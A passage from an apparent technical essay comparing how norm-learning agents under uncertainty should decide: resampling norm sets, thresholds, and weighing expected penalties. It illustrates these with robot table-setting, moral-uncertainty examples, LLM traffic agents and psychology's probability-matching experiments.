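In the theorems, the period *K* is the length of the task, after which the environment starts again, and regret compares the agent with the best plan for a task of that length. The bounds grow in proportion to *K*, but this is not a reason to sample more often within a task, because a 20-step task is still 20 steps long if the agent draws a new norm set at every step.

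### Obligations that outlast a draw

Suppose a farmer must pay the cleaner within 30 steps, and needs 25 of them to catch up with the cleaner and hand over the apples. The farmer sets out just after a draw that included this obligation. With *K* = 10, the farmer draws again after 10 and 20 steps, and finishes only if both draws include the obligation. If the obligation has a probability of 0.8 throughout, the chance that both draws include it is 0.8² = 0.64. If the probability is 0.5, the chance falls to 0.25.

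If the farmer drops the chase at the first redraw and resumes it at the second, the farmer will miss the deadline, because only ten steps remain and the work takes at least 15. The table gives the chance of finishing for other periods.

| New draw every | Redraws before the farmer finishes | *p* = 0.95 | *p* = 0.8 | *p* = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 steps | 4 | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.06 |
| 10 steps | 2 | 0.90 | 0.64 | 0.25 |
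| 15 steps | 1 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 25 steps | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

These chances apply to a farmer that has already set out, which it does only if the first draw included the obligation. With *K* = 10, the overall chance of payment is therefore *p*³. A farmer that thinks the obligation is 80% likely pays about 51% of the time, and one that thinks it is 50% likely pays about 13% of the time. Thompson sampling is supposed to make an agent follow a norm as often as the norm is likely to hold, but the agent complies much less often when an obligation outlasts the period.

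Abandoned attempts also add to the farmer's losses. Suppose the farmer loses 1 by completing all 25 steps, spread evenly across them, and loses 10 by violating the obligation if it is real, which is 50% likely. On average, the farmer loses 1 if it always complies and 5 if it never does. If it draws once and keeps to the result, it loses 3 on average. If it draws again every ten steps, it loses 4.7 on average, almost as much as if it never complied, because it often bears part of the loss from complying as well as the loss from a violation.

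Prohibitions don't have this problem, because an agent complies with a ban at each step simply by not doing something.

### When to draw again

Making the period at least as long as the longest deadline only partly solves the problem. For the farmer, *K* would have to be at least 30, and a task that begins late in a period would still run into the next draw. The longer period also applies to every other norm, so the newcomer in the orchard would follow its outdated draw for longer.

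Treating active obligations separately works better. When an obligation comes into force, the agent draws once to decide whether to follow it, and keeps to that decision until it fulfills the obligation or the deadline passes. It still redraws the other norms every *K* steps. The farmer then sets out with probability *p*, and once it has set out, it fails to finish only if the chase itself fails.

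Without the deadline, a farmer that never catches the cleaner would chase it forever. The agent may finish a task after it has stopped believing in the obligation, but this wastes at most the effort of finishing that task. Under the mean-field approximation, the norms are independent, so the agent can easily redraw some and keep others. With an exact posterior, it would have to redraw norms conditionally on those it keeps.

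Another option is to draw again only when the agent has learned something. Osband and colleagues did this in a version of RiverSwim that never resets. Their agent drew a new model whenever the number of times it had taken a particular action in a particular position doubled. The periods are short at first, when each observation changes the agent's beliefs a lot, and lengthen as it gains experience. Total regret over 10,000 steps was about 106, against 3,640 for the algorithm used as a comparison.

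An agent can tie redrawing to evidence even more simply when the norms are separate. To include a norm with probability *p*, it can draw a threshold θ uniformly between 0 and 1 and include the norm if *p* is at least θ. Thompson sampling with independent norms is therefore thresholding with a new random θ for each norm at each draw.

If the agent keeps its numbers instead of replacing them every *K* steps, its behaviour changes only when evidence moves a probability across one of them. Suppose the farmer has drawn 0.6 for the obligation to pay. It keeps chasing the cleaner while its belief drifts between 0.7 and 0.8, and gives up only if its belief falls below 0.6. But a farmer that never replaces the number has an arbitrary threshold of 0.6 and no longer explores. It could instead draw a new number for each obligation when no obligation is active, which would let it keep exploring and still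 finish fulfilling any obligation it had started on. Oldenburg and Tan did not test any of these remedies.

### Drawing lots between moral theories

People who are unsure which moral theory is right face a similar choice, and one proposal is that they should also draw lots. This method is sometimes called sortition, after the practice of choosing officials at random. Suppose someone has a credence of 1% in Kantian ethics, 30% in average utilitarianism, which aims at the highest average well-being, and 69% in total utilitarianism, which aims at the highest total. They draw a random number between 0 and 100 and act on the theory whose share it falls in until the next draw. They might draw again every day, or whenever their credences change.

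Sampling a norm set and following it for a period does not require comparing how much is at stake under different theories. It also prevents a theory with a tiny probability and enormous stakes from determining every choice.

The drawback is that the stakes don't count at all. Suppose a policy to restrict population growth is worth +5 according to average utilitarianism and −100 according to total utilitarianism, while doing nothing is worth 0 on both. Someone who gives each theory 50% and draws average utilitarianism will adopt the policy, although its expected value is −47.5. Norm sampling has the same defect, since at *p* = 0.3 the newcomer stays out in three draws out of ten whether a violation is worth −2 or −2,000. Defenders of sortition reply that sensitivity to stakes isn't always a virtue. If a group of friends always eats where the most insistent one wants to eat, the others may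 reasonably object.

A different objection concerns the repeated draws. Someone has put $10 in one of two envelopes and fake money in the other. You can buy either envelope for $1, and then have 100 chances to swap it for the other at $1 per swap. You are 55% confident that the money is in the first envelope. Buying that one and keeping it is sensible, with an expected profit of $4.50. Buying the other one and keeping it would still make $3.50 on average.

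Now suppose you draw lots again at each chance to swap, and swap whenever the draw comes up as the envelope you don't have. Two successive draws disagree with probability 2 × 0.55 × 0.45, or 49.5%, so you will make about 50 swaps and pay about $50 to try to win $10.

One reply is that a person's view of what is valuable changes with each draw of a moral theory, so there is no single sum of money that they are wasting. They are still inconsistent over time, but that may be acceptable if it keeps improbable theories from taking over. But the objection doesn't depend on money. Suppose that, under both theories, each swap is slightly wrong and more than ten swaps are worse than ending up with either envelope. A person who keeps drawing lots will then almost certainly do something that is worse under both theories than sticking with either envelope. A change of view can't excuse that, because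 it is wrong under both views. A norm learner can't use the reply at all, since it measures all its losses in the same reward.

The objection depends on how often the agent draws without new evidence. If you draw at every tenth chance, you make about five swaps and lose 90 cents on average. If you draw only at the start, or only when you learn something, you never swap, because you learn nothing during the game about where the money is. Your expected profit is then $4.05, 45 cents less than the best you can do. The objection is devastating for an agent that redraws at every step, still serious for one that redraws after a fixed period shorter than its tasks, and minor for one that waits for evidence.

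This harm also requires that switching wastes effort. A newcomer that stays out of the orchard today and goes in tomorrow loses nothing by the change itself, so a fixed period does little harm of this kind for prohibitions. But a farmer that sets out to deliver apples to the cleaner and turns back after 20 steps has wasted those steps and still owes the apples.

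## The case for weighing every candidate norm

An agent that applies a threshold or draws a norm set ends up with a definite list of norms, and it then plans as if it were certain of that list. It could instead keep its uncertainty and plan around it. For each plan it would work out the average loss, given everything it believes about the norms, and then choose the plan with the smallest:

$$\text{expected loss} = b + \sum_{\nu\ \text{broken}} p_\nu\, C(\nu)$$

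Here *b* is what the agent gives up by following the plan. The sum runs over the candidate norms that the plan would break, each with its own probability and violation cost. For one norm and one decision, this rule reduces to the threshold *b*/*C*, but with several norms its choices can differ from those of any threshold. For example, an agent that adds up the expected penalties doesn't take the lone apple when about 20 norms, each unlikely to hold, prohibit taking it.

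The formula works only if the penalties add up. If a second violation meant expulsion from the settlement, the agent would also need to know how likely the norms are to hold at the same time.

### A robot that lays the table

Shah, Li and Shah (2019) developed this approach in *Planning with Uncertain Specifications (PUnS)* for robots that learn a task by watching people do it. They write each possible specification as a formula in linear temporal logic, a formal language for statements about order and time that can express "never", "eventually" and "not until". After the demonstrations, the robot has a probability that each formula is the correct one. Each formula corresponds to a norm set because it covers everything the robot must and must not do.

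In a version of an example from *Interactive Robot Training for Non-Markov Tasks* (Shah, Wadhwania and Shah, 2020), a robot can place a fork, a bowl and a plate. With probability 0.3, the correct specification has three requirements: the robot must never place the fork, it must place the bowl at some point, and it must not place the bowl until the plate is down. With probability 0.7, only the first two requirements apply.

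A robot that puts down the plate and then the bowl satisfies both specifications. A robot that draws one specification at random gets the looser one 70% of the time, and then has no reason to put down the plate. If it skips the plate whenever it can, it breaks the correct specification in 0.7 × 0.3 = 21% of tasks. A robot that applies a threshold of 0.95 to each requirement gets 30% of tasks wrong, because it obeys the requirements for the fork and the bowl, which are certain, but ignores the 30% chance that the plate has to come first.

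The safe plan may waste the effort of placing a plate that isn't needed. It is worthwhile if a violation is at least 3.3 times as bad as that effort.

### Four ways to satisfy an uncertain specification

A robot can't always satisfy every candidate, so it needs a way to choose between them. Shah, Li and Shah compare four criteria, using an agent that moves between the corners of a small map. In one example, the candidates require a visit to corner A (probability 0.4), B (0.25) or C (0.35), and they are compatible because the agent can visit all three. In another, the candidates conflict because two with a combined probability of 0.2 require a visit to A or to B and forbid C, while a third, with probability 0.8, requires a visit to C.

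| Criterion | What the agent tries to do | Compatible candidates | Conflicting candidates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most likely | Satisfy the single most probable candidate | Visits A, and B or C only by chance | Visits C |
| Maximum coverage | Satisfy as many candidates as possible, however improbable | Visits A, B and C | Visits A and B |
| Minimum regret | Satisfy candidates with the largest total probability | Visits A, B and C | Visits C |
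| Chance constrained, with a 0.3 risk of failure | Keep the likeliest candidates until they total at least 0.7, then do the same for those | Visits A and C | Visits C |

Shah and colleagues intend maximum coverage for cases in which each specification comes from a different expert and the robot should satisfy as many experts as possible. It looks like a bad choice in the conflicting case, where the agent gives up an 80% chance of being right to satisfy two unlikely candidates. Shah and colleagues consider minimum regret the natural choice when the robot has learned from demonstrations. The other two criteria need less computation when a few candidates hold most of the probability.

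Under minimum regret, an execution of the task scores +1 for each candidate it satisfies and −1 for each it doesn't, weighted by the candidate's probability. The plate followed by the bowl scores 1.0, the bowl without the plate scores 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4, and anything involving the fork scores −1.0. If *q* is the probability that the execution satisfies the correct specification, its score is 2*q* − 1, so maximising the score maximises the robot's chance of doing the task correctly. This criterion treats a misplaced spoon and a smashed bowl alike, and it minimises expected loss only if every failure is equally bad and every successful plan takes the same effort.

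Shah and colleagues tested three of the criteria on a robot arm that had to place eight objects. It had to stack three of the objects (a dinner plate, a small plate and a bowl) in that order, which left 6,720 valid sequences out of 40,320. The robot's beliefs came from 30 human demonstrations and covered 25 candidate formulas, of which the correct one was only the fourth most likely.

| Criterion | Formulas used | States in the combined specification | Violations in 20 robot runs | Violations in 20,000 simulated runs | Different sequences in simulation |
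|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum regret | 25 | 3,025 | 0 | 3 | 1,962 |
| Chance constrained, 0.1 | 4 | 449 | 0 | 5 | 4,253 |
| Chance constrained, 0.3 | 3 | 353 | 0 | 13 | 4,882 |
| Most likely | 1 | 193 | 8 | 10,080 | 10,215 |

The most likely formula lacked one of the ordering constraints, and a robot that relied on it failed about half the time, as expected if it placed two of the stacked objects in a random order. The robot that used the three most likely formulas almost never failed. None of the three was correct, but satisfying all of them at once was enough to get the order right.

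The robot also became less flexible as it took more formulas into account. Under minimum regret it used fewer than a third of the valid sequences, because it obeyed constraints that didn't exist. That hardly matters for laying a table, where one good sequence is enough, but needless constraints could cause problems in other tasks. In their follow-up, Shah and colleagues had the robot perform the version of the task it was most uncertain about, then asked a teacher whether that version was acceptable.

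### What Kira should have for dinner

Philosophers have worked on the same problem for people who are unsure which moral theory is right. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, give the example of Kira, who is choosing between a pork pie, linguine with clams and a lentil curry. She likes the pie best and the curry least. She divides her credence between four views. According to Human Welfare, only the welfare of people counts. Vertebrate Welfare adds pigs but treats the welfare of clams as negligible, and Animal Welfare includes both pigs and clams. No Pork is an absolute ban on eating pork.

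| | Human Welfare (40%) | Vertebrate Welfare (30%) | Animal Welfare (10%) | No Pork (20%) | Probability that the dish is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pork pie | permissible | wrong | wrong | wrong | 0.6 |
| Linguine with clams | wrong | permissible | wrong | permissible | 0.5 |
| Lentil curry | wrong | wrong | permissible | permissible | 0.7 |

Under a rule called My Favourite Theory, Kira follows the view she finds most probable and eats the pie. This is the "most likely" criterion again, and its weakness is that the answer depends on how she counts theories. Newberry and Ord imagine someone who is 10% sure of egoism and 90% sure of utilitarianism, with the 90% divided equally among ten variants. Egoism is then the favourite theory, because each variant gets only 9%.

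A norm learner has this problem in an extreme form. When each of 68 candidate norms has a probability of 0.05, the single most likely norm set is the empty one. An agent that acted on it would follow no norms, even though it is 97% sure that at least one holds.

Under My Favourite Option, Kira chooses the dish most likely to be permissible, which is the linguine at 50%. This is the minimum regret criterion under another name, and it also doesn't account for how bad each mistake would be. According to Human Welfare, choosing the wrong dish makes dinner slightly less enjoyable, while according to the views that count pigs, choosing the pie is a serious wrong.

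A third rule, maximising expected choiceworthiness, takes the stakes into account. Choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for an option according to a theory, and Kira averages it over the theories. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, defend a form of this as the default, with exceptions for cases in which the average isn't well defined. Newberry and Ord think it would plausibly lead Kira to the curry, but they don't assign numbers. Here is one way to do so, with each step down in Kira's enjoyment counting as a loss of 1:

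| | Human Welfare (40%) | Vertebrate Welfare (30%) | Animal Welfare (10%) | No Pork (20%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pork pie | 0 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 12 |
| Linguine with clams | 1 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 1.4 |
| Lentil curry | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1.1 |

The pie is clearly the worst choice, but the curry is only slightly better than the linguine. If the loss from eating the clams under Animal Welfare were less than 7, the linguine would be the best choice.

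Newberry and Ord propose a moral parliament. Kira imagines 100 delegates, 40 for Human Welfare, 30 for Vertebrate Welfare, 10 for Animal Welfare and 20 for No Pork. The delegates bargain and then use proportional chances voting, in which each dish's chance of winning equals its share of the votes. Without the bargaining, Kira would in effect be drawing a theory at random. The bargaining is supposed to produce compromises, because even a small group of delegates could win the draw. Newberry and Ord expect the delegates to settle on the curry, since none would strongly object to it.

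With the numbers above, that's doubtful for a single dinner. If everyone votes for their favourite and the No Pork delegates choose linguine, the pie has a 40% chance, the linguine 50% and the curry 10%. The Human Welfare delegates then lose 0.7 on average. They would lose 1 by agreeing on the linguine and 2 by agreeing on the curry, so they should keep voting for the pie. The others would have to offer them something else, such as votes on a later decision. This is allowed by Newberry and Ord, who also suggest that the delegates should believe that chance will decide, while in fact the dish with the most votes wins, so Kira would have the linguine.

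### When a threshold forbids everything

Suppose Kira treats "don't eat the pie", "don't eat the linguine" and "don't eat the curry" as three prohibitions and applies a threshold to each. Their probabilities are 0.6, 0.5 and 0.7, so with θ = 0.5 she has to obey all three. Yet she is certain that at least one dish is permissible, because each of the four theories permits one.

Philosophers know this problem from the lottery paradox. In a fair lottery with 1,000 tickets and one winner, each ticket is 99.9% likely to lose. Someone who believes whatever is at least 99% likely will believe of each ticket that it will lose, and also that one ticket will win. These beliefs can't all be true.

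Raising the threshold doesn't help Kira much. Between 0.5 and 0.6, only the linguine remains. Between 0.6 and 0.7 she rules out only the curry, and above 0.7 she rules out nothing. In both cases she eats the pie because she likes it best. She may also eat the pie at 0.5 or below. If she has to eat something and each prohibition carries the same penalty, the three penalties cancel out and she chooses by taste. So at almost every threshold Kira eats the pie, which has by far the highest expected loss, and she never eats the curry, which has the lowest.

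If exactly one of *n* options is permissible, a threshold above 1 − 1/*n* can never forbid all of them. For three options, that means any threshold above two-thirds. Oldenburg and Tan's threshold of 0.95 can forbid every option once there are 20 or more. If 19 of the 20 seats in a meeting hall belong to someone and a newcomer has no idea which one is free, each seat is 95% likely to be taken. The threshold then forbids every seat, so the newcomer will stand, even if standing would cause more offence than taking someone's seat.

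A low threshold is more likely to rule out every available action, and serious violations call for low thresholds. With θ = 0.1, an agent that must choose between two actions will reject both if each has a 10% chance of being wrong. Setting the threshold with the formula *b*/*C* avoids this mistake only if *b* includes the risk of whatever the agent does instead. Including that risk means comparing whole plans, so the threshold no longer saves the agent any work.

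An agent that draws a complete moral theory eats the pie in 40% of draws, but it can't contradict itself in this way, because any theory it draws permits at least one dish.

Thompson sampling loses this advantage if it draws each prohibition independently, as under the mean-field approximation. The probability that all three dishes are ruled out is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.21. In a further 6% of draws, none is ruled out, although no theory permits all three. Altogether, 47% of draws give a combination of prohibitions that matches none of the four theories.

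Treating the prohibitions as independent doesn't cause this problem for an agent that weighs them. To compare the dishes, Kira needs only the probability that each is wrong and the average loss if it is, and links between the prohibitions don't affect the sum.

Weighing the norms still requires accurate probabilities, and the mean-field approximation can distort them. With the two overlapping norms at the stranger's orchard, the expected penalty for going in is about 10 under the exact probabilities and about 19 under the mean-field ones. A newcomer that weighs the norms stays out for an ordinary apple either way. But if a meal there were worth 15, the newcomer should go in, and it would stay out if it used the mean-field probabilities.

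### A plan that no hypothesis recommends

The best plan under uncertainty may be one that the agent would never choose if it knew the truth. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, use a well-known example in which 100 miners are trapped in one of two shafts and floodwater is coming. You think the miners are equally likely to be in either shaft, and you can block only one. If you block the shaft they are in, you save them all, but if you block the other, they all drown. If you block neither, ten of them die.

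Blocking either shaft leads to 50 deaths on average, and blocking neither leads to 10. An agent that samples a hypothesis about where the miners are and acts on it will always block a shaft, however often it resamples, because each hypothesis favours blocking the shaft it places them in. A threshold of 0.95 happens to give the right result, since neither "block shaft A" nor "block shaft B" is likely enough to count as an obligation. A threshold of 0.5 counts both as obligations, and the agent can't fulfil both.

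Cases like this example come up in everyday life. A guest who doesn't know whether the household shakes hands or bows may do best to nod and smile, which is slightly wrong under either custom.

### Too much to compute

Once an agent has a probability for each norm, weighing prohibitions takes little computation. Obligations are harder, because the agent has to track which ones are in force and how long remains for each. An obligation with a 20-step deadline is either inactive or has one of 20 possible times left, so it has 21 possible states. Ten such obligations have 21¹⁰ combinations, or about 17 trillion, not counting the possible locations of the apples.

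Shah, Li and Shah face the same difficulty. Their method combines the candidate formulas into a single machine that records progress on all of them, and in the worst case the machine's size grows exponentially with the number of formulas. In practice many combinations of states can't occur, since an agent that has satisfied the strict specification can't have failed the looser one. Leaving these out reduces 12 states to five in their small example. For the dinner table, 25 formulas needed 3,025 states. Multiplying these by the 256 possible arrangements of the objects gave 774,400 states to plan over, which an ordinary desktop computer could handle.

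Dropping the least likely candidates saves even more. With four formulas instead of 25, the robot needed about a seventh as many states and made two more mistakes in 20,000 runs.

An agent that can draw one norm set can also draw 100 and choose the plan that does best on average across them, without listing all 2⁶⁸ sets. But it must include some cautious plans among its options, because planning separately for each draw would never lead it to leave both mine shafts open. It may also miss unlikely norms. A norm with a probability of one in a thousand appears in only about 10% of such batches, which is a serious gap if breaking that norm would be a disaster.

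### Comparing the stakes

Moral theories raise a deeper difficulty. Kira's expected losses treat a loss of 1 under Human Welfare as equal to a loss of 1 under Animal Welfare, and it isn't obvious what would make them equal. A strict ban on pork, for example, gives no way to measure a violation in units of enjoyment.

The choice of units can determine the answer. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant imagine Jane, who wants to give her fortune to charity. She has 60% credence in a theory on which deworming children is five times as choiceworthy per dollar as funding soup kitchens, and 40% in a theory on which the ratio is reversed. If the two theories' units are equal, giving everything to deworming has the highest expected value. But if one unit of the second theory is worth more than 1.5 units of the first, giving everything to soup kitchens does.

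Kaczmarek and colleagues propose a form of bargaining that avoids the comparison. Each theory gets a share of Jane's money equal to its probability, and imaginary representatives of the theories may then trade. Here they have nothing to trade, so 60% goes to deworming and 40% to soup kitchens, whatever units the theories use.

Trade helps when the theories recommend actions that work against each other. Suppose Jane gives equal credence to a theory that favours a fertility charity and one that favours a contraception charity. If she gives half her money to each, the effects cancel out. Malaria nets have some value under both theories, so the theories' representatives agree to spend everything on those. They choose the allocation with the largest product of the two theories' gains over what would happen without a deal. Multiplying one theory's values by ten makes every product ten times as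 large, so the choice stays the same. An agent maximising expected value would instead give everything to the charity favoured by the theory with the larger numbers.

Money is easy to divide, but a newcomer can't carry out 30% of a decision to enter an orchard and eat an apple. It could enter on some days and stay out on others, which is close to what sampling does.

A norm learner has less need of such devices, since it measures apples and violations in the same reward. But someone still has to set the penalty for each violation. Oldenburg and Tan set every penalty to 1, so their agents treat a ban on moving while facing north as being as serious as a ban on theft. How well weighing works depends on these penalties, while an agent with a fixed threshold of 0.95 can decide which norms to obey without them.

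### Improbable norms with enormous penalties

An agent that maximises expected value may let a very unlikely theory determine what it does, which philosophers call fanaticism. Kaczmarek and colleagues give the example of a donor who is almost sure that the best charity is one that saves children from malaria, but has heard of another that claims to save souls from eternal damnation. If a soul is worth enough more than a life, even a tiny credence in the second charity's claim gives that charity the higher expected value.

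For the newcomer, a prohibition with a probability of one in a million and a penalty of 100 million would add 100 to the expected loss from an apple worth 1. This can't happen with 68 fixed candidates and a penalty of 1 for each. It could happen to an agent that invents its own candidate norms and estimates the penalties from what people say, because anybody could then control its behaviour by describing a terrible enough punishment.

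One remedy is to cap the penalties. In a moral parliament, a theory gets no more delegates for assigning higher stakes, so its influence stays in proportion to its probability. But Newberry and Ord concede that the parliament can then make inconsistent choices. Suppose three equally likely theories rank three options as A, B, C; as B, C, A; and as C, A, B. In pairwise votes, A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each with two-thirds of the delegates. Someone who follows such votes one at a time can make a series of decisions that every theory ranks below another available series. The parliament could avoid this by deciding everything at once, but the computation would be infeasible.

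Newberry and Ord cite a result that every way of handling uncertainty is either reckless about tiny probabilities, too timid about large stakes, or inconsistent. Kaczmarek and colleagues count bargaining's resistance to fanaticism in its favour, but acknowledge that philosophers disagree about whether fanaticism is a mistake.

### Agents that weigh rules against circumstances

Two recent systems weigh rules against the situation, but neither has to find out which rules exist. *Normative active inference* (Constant, Albarracin and Friston, 2025) simulates a self-driving car that must decide whether to cross a solid centre line. Active inference is a theory, originally from neuroscience, in which an agent picks the plan whose expected results best match its preferences and leave it least uncertain. The car starts with a 12.5% probability that there is an emergency, in which case it should move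 over. It expects to hear a siren 87.5% of the time in an emergency and 12.5% of the time otherwise, so by Bayes' rule a single siren raises the probability of an emergency to 50%.

The car has a strong preference against being honked at, and it expects honking if it crosses a full line. Its preference for reaching the other lane is mild in normal conditions and much stronger in an emergency. In the simulations, it stayed in its lane when the line was full and there was no siren, and crossed despite the honking when there was one. Constant and colleagues set all these preferences and expectations by hand, so the simulations show that the method can produce sensible behaviour, but not that a car could learn it.

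They also suggest that a light on the roof could show how confident the car is in its plan. An agent that weighs every candidate norm is harder for others to predict than one with a known threshold, and the light would partly make up for that.

Yehia, Mohamed and colleagues (2026) combined weighing with a threshold in *PAVE*, which places language-model agents in a simulated town with traffic rules. Before deciding whether to break a rule, an agent scores the situation from 1 to 100 on the risk of getting caught, how many others are complying, how strongly others would disapprove, the benefit to itself and the legitimacy of breaking the rule. Legitimacy requires that obeying would cause real harm, that the violation is as small as possible and that no lawful alternative would do. If the legitimacy score is below the agent's personal threshold, which ranged from 40 to 75, the agent must comply.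 Otherwise it weighs the other scores.

With GPT-4o as the underlying model, agents escaping a café fire broke the relevant traffic rules 81% of the time and unrelated rules 2% of the time. When the agents were late for a meeting and saw others jaywalk, they jaywalked too 4% of the time. Yehia and colleagues then removed the threshold but kept all five scores. Jaywalking by late agents rose to 39%, and violations of unrelated rules during the fire rose to 21%.

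This is some evidence against leaving a language model free to weigh everything, at least with the 2024 models tested. But the test was not entirely fair. The instructions for scoring legitimacy said that time pressure doesn't make a violation necessary, and their example gave running a red light under time pressure a score of 12. With thresholds of 40 or more, the agents could hardly have jaywalked without ignoring their instructions. The agents without a threshold had the same scoring instructions and still crossed nearly ten times as often.

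## Probability matching as a decision rule

Oldenburg and Tan call their sampling rule probability matching. Psychologists have used the same term since the 1950s for a habit that many of them consider a mistake. The two are only partly alike, because a norm learner and a person in the psychologists' experiments match different things.

### Three things called matching

In the usual experiment, people predict which of two lights will come on next. If the green light comes on 75% of the time, many people predict green about 75% of the time. Predicting each outcome as often as it occurs is called *frequency matching*.

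An agent that uses Thompson sampling matches its draws to its own beliefs, which change as it learns. *Probability matching and reinforcement learning* defines probability matching in a third way, as choosing each action with the probability that it is the best choice.

Norm sampling is Thompson sampling, and it already differs from frequency matching after one observation. With the numbers used at the start, seeing one person stay out of the orchard raises the probability of a ban from 5% to 9%. A newcomer that samples norms then stays out in 9% of draws, while one that matches frequencies always stays out, because everyone it has seen so far has stayed out.

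Frequency matching and norm sampling also differ in the long run. In the same example, residents stay out 27% of the time even when there is no ban. A frequency matcher does the same, however long it watches them. A norm sampler eventually becomes almost certain that there is no ban and goes in every time. The lights stay unpredictable whatever a person learns about them, but a newcomer can gather evidence about whether the ban exists.

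Thompson sampling normally also leads to the third kind of matching. If the ban has a 30% chance of being real and is worth obeying if it is, staying out has a 30% chance of being the best choice, and the newcomer stays out in 30% of draws. But this requires accurate beliefs, which the mean-field approximation doesn't always provide. An agent could also match in this way without Thompson sampling, by drawing each action separately at every step.

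### What matching loses

Suppose that one light comes on 70% of the time and each flash is independent of the last. A person who matches predicts the common light 70% of the time and is then right 70% of the time. They predict the rare light the other 30% of the time and are right 30% of the time. Altogether they are right in

$$0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 0.58$$

or 58% of trials. A person who always predicts the common light, which psychologists call maximising, is right in 70%.

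| Probability of the common outcome | Right when matching | Right when maximising | Loss from matching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| 0.7 | 58% | 70% | 12 points |
| 0.75 | 62.5% | 75% | 12.5 points |
| 0.9 | 82% | 90% | 8 points |
| 0.99 | 98% | 99% | 1 point |

The loss from probability matching is largest when the more likely outcome has a probability of 75%, which many of the experiments use. The loss is zero when the two outcomes are equally likely, because either guess is equally good, and it is small when one outcome is nearly certain.

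The same arithmetic applies to a single draw of a norm. If the ban is 30% likely, a newcomer that samples chooses correctly 58% of the time, and one that always goes in chooses correctly 70% of the time. This comparison treats going in when it is banned and staying out when it is allowed as equally bad, which they rarely are.

### Why randomising can't improve a single decision

Unequal costs don't rescue matching. Let *q* be the probability that the newcomer stays out. Its expected loss is

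$$L(q) = q\,L_{\text{out}} + (1-q)\,L_{\text{in}}$$

where the two terms on the right are the expected losses from staying out and from going in. This is a weighted average, and an average can't be lower than the smaller of the numbers that go into it. At *p* = 0.3, where staying out of the orchard loses 1 and going in loses 3 on average, sampling gives *q* = 0.3 and an expected loss of 2.4. Every increase in *q* lowers the loss until the newcomer always stays out.

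Randomising does no harm when the two options are equally good. In the orchard, that happens only at the threshold of 0.1.

The argument also applies to a long stay in the settlement if each option is a complete plan for what to do after every possible observation. Some fixed plan then does at least as well as any lottery over plans. Even a newcomer that wants to experiment could work out in advance when to do so. Thompson sampling is useful because the best such plan is usually too hard to find. The regret bounds limit the agent's expected loss from drawing at random instead.

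An agent with no probabilities for whether a norm holds may have a reason to randomise. Suppose the newcomer wants to limit how much worse it could do than someone who knew the truth. It does worse by 1 if it stays out and there's no ban, and by 9 if it goes in and there is one. If it stays out with probability 0.9, its expected shortfall is 0.9 in either case, which is lower than the worst case of either fixed choice. But this isn't probability matching, because the probability of staying out depends only on the sizes of the two shortfalls. It would be the same whether the newcomer had seen one person avoid the orchard or a hundred.

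### The experiments with lights

*Probability matching in choice under uncertainty* (2009) calls probability matching a longstanding puzzle in psychology and economics, because people keep doing it although it pays less than maximising. The researchers found that, in choices with money at stake, people matched even when there were no patterns to exploit. Many matchers rated maximising as the better strategy once the researchers described it to them. This suggests that matching comes from a mistaken intuition that people can correct but often don't.

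*An Economist's Perspective on Probability Matching* (Vulkan, 2000) surveys the experiments in which people repeatedly choose between two options. Economists had cited matching as evidence that people learn by adapting to results instead of maximising expected utility. Vulkan found conflicting views about what "probability matching" meant and whether the data were valid, and tried to clarify which parts of the behaviour challenge the idea that people maximise.

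A group's average can look like probability matching even when nobody in the group is matching. If half of the group always predicts green and the other half guesses at random, the group predicts green 75% of the time. A person can also match without randomising, by repeatedly predicting green three times and then red once. If the lights are independent, this person is right 62.5% of the time, the same as someone who matches by randomising.

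Knowing more about probability doesn't seem to reliably prevent probability matching. In *To maximize or randomize?*, a study of matching in financial decisions, Lo, Marlowe and Zhang (2021) found that people who had taken classes in probability and statistics randomised more. So did people who said they had found a pattern in the game.

### Looking for a pattern

That second group fits an explanation that makes matching look more sensible. In *The smart potential behind probability matching*, Gaissmaier and Schooler (2008) suggest that matching may be a by-product of looking for patterns, even in random sequences, rather than a strategy. People who guess from imagined patterns end up guessing each outcome about as often as it occurs. Earlier studies had supported this explanation by showing that people maximised more when a second task occupied their verbal working memory, presumably because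 they were less able to search for patterns.

Gaissmaier and Schooler argue that searching for patterns can be worthwhile because real sequences often have them. If the lights repeat the sequence green, green, green, red, someone who spots the pattern can be right every time, while someone who always predicts green is right 75% of the time.

Searching for a pattern doesn't require matching, though. People see which light comes on whatever they predict, so they could predict green every time while watching for a pattern, and change their predictions only once they had found one. They would lose nothing if the sequence were random. This defence is therefore better as an explanation of why people match than as a justification for matching.

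Norms can also follow patterns. Suppose residents pick apples six days a week and keep out of the orchard on the seventh. A newcomer that notices the pattern can comply perfectly. One that considers only a permanent ban, and samples it with some probability, will stay out on days chosen at random. The remedy is to add "keep out on the seventh day" to the list of candidate norms, because sampling can't find a norm that isn't on the list.

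### Acting on a few samples

Another defence of probability matching starts from the effort that thinking takes. *Rational variability in children's causal inferences* (2013) proposes that some of the variation in children's answers to the same question may be rational. Researchers had usually attributed this variation to noise, such as a child being overloaded or misunderstanding the task. Under the Sampling Hypothesis, it may instead arise because children unconsciously but systematically select hypotheses that could explain what they have seen.

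If a mind can examine its beliefs only by drawing samples from them, matching may be a good use of time. Take an answer that is 70% likely to be right, and suppose that a person draws one or more samples and gives the answer that comes up most often:

| Samples drawn | Right answers |
|---|---|
| None (guess at random) | 50% |
| 1 | 58% |
| 3 | 61% |
| 5 | 63% |
| Unlimited | 70% |

The first sample adds eight percentage points, and the next two together add only about three. A person who wants the most right answers per hour does best with one sample when drawing it takes between about 3% and 16% of the time needed to give the answer. If drawing a sample takes less time than that, more samples are better, and if it takes more, a random guess is better.

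This is a good argument for matching when probabilities are hard to obtain. It fails for Oldenburg and Tan's agents because they already store a probability for each of the 68 candidate norms, and comparing a stored number with a threshold is no more work than drawing a random number. The argument would apply to an agent that could draw norm sets from the exact posterior but could not calculate the probability of any single norm.

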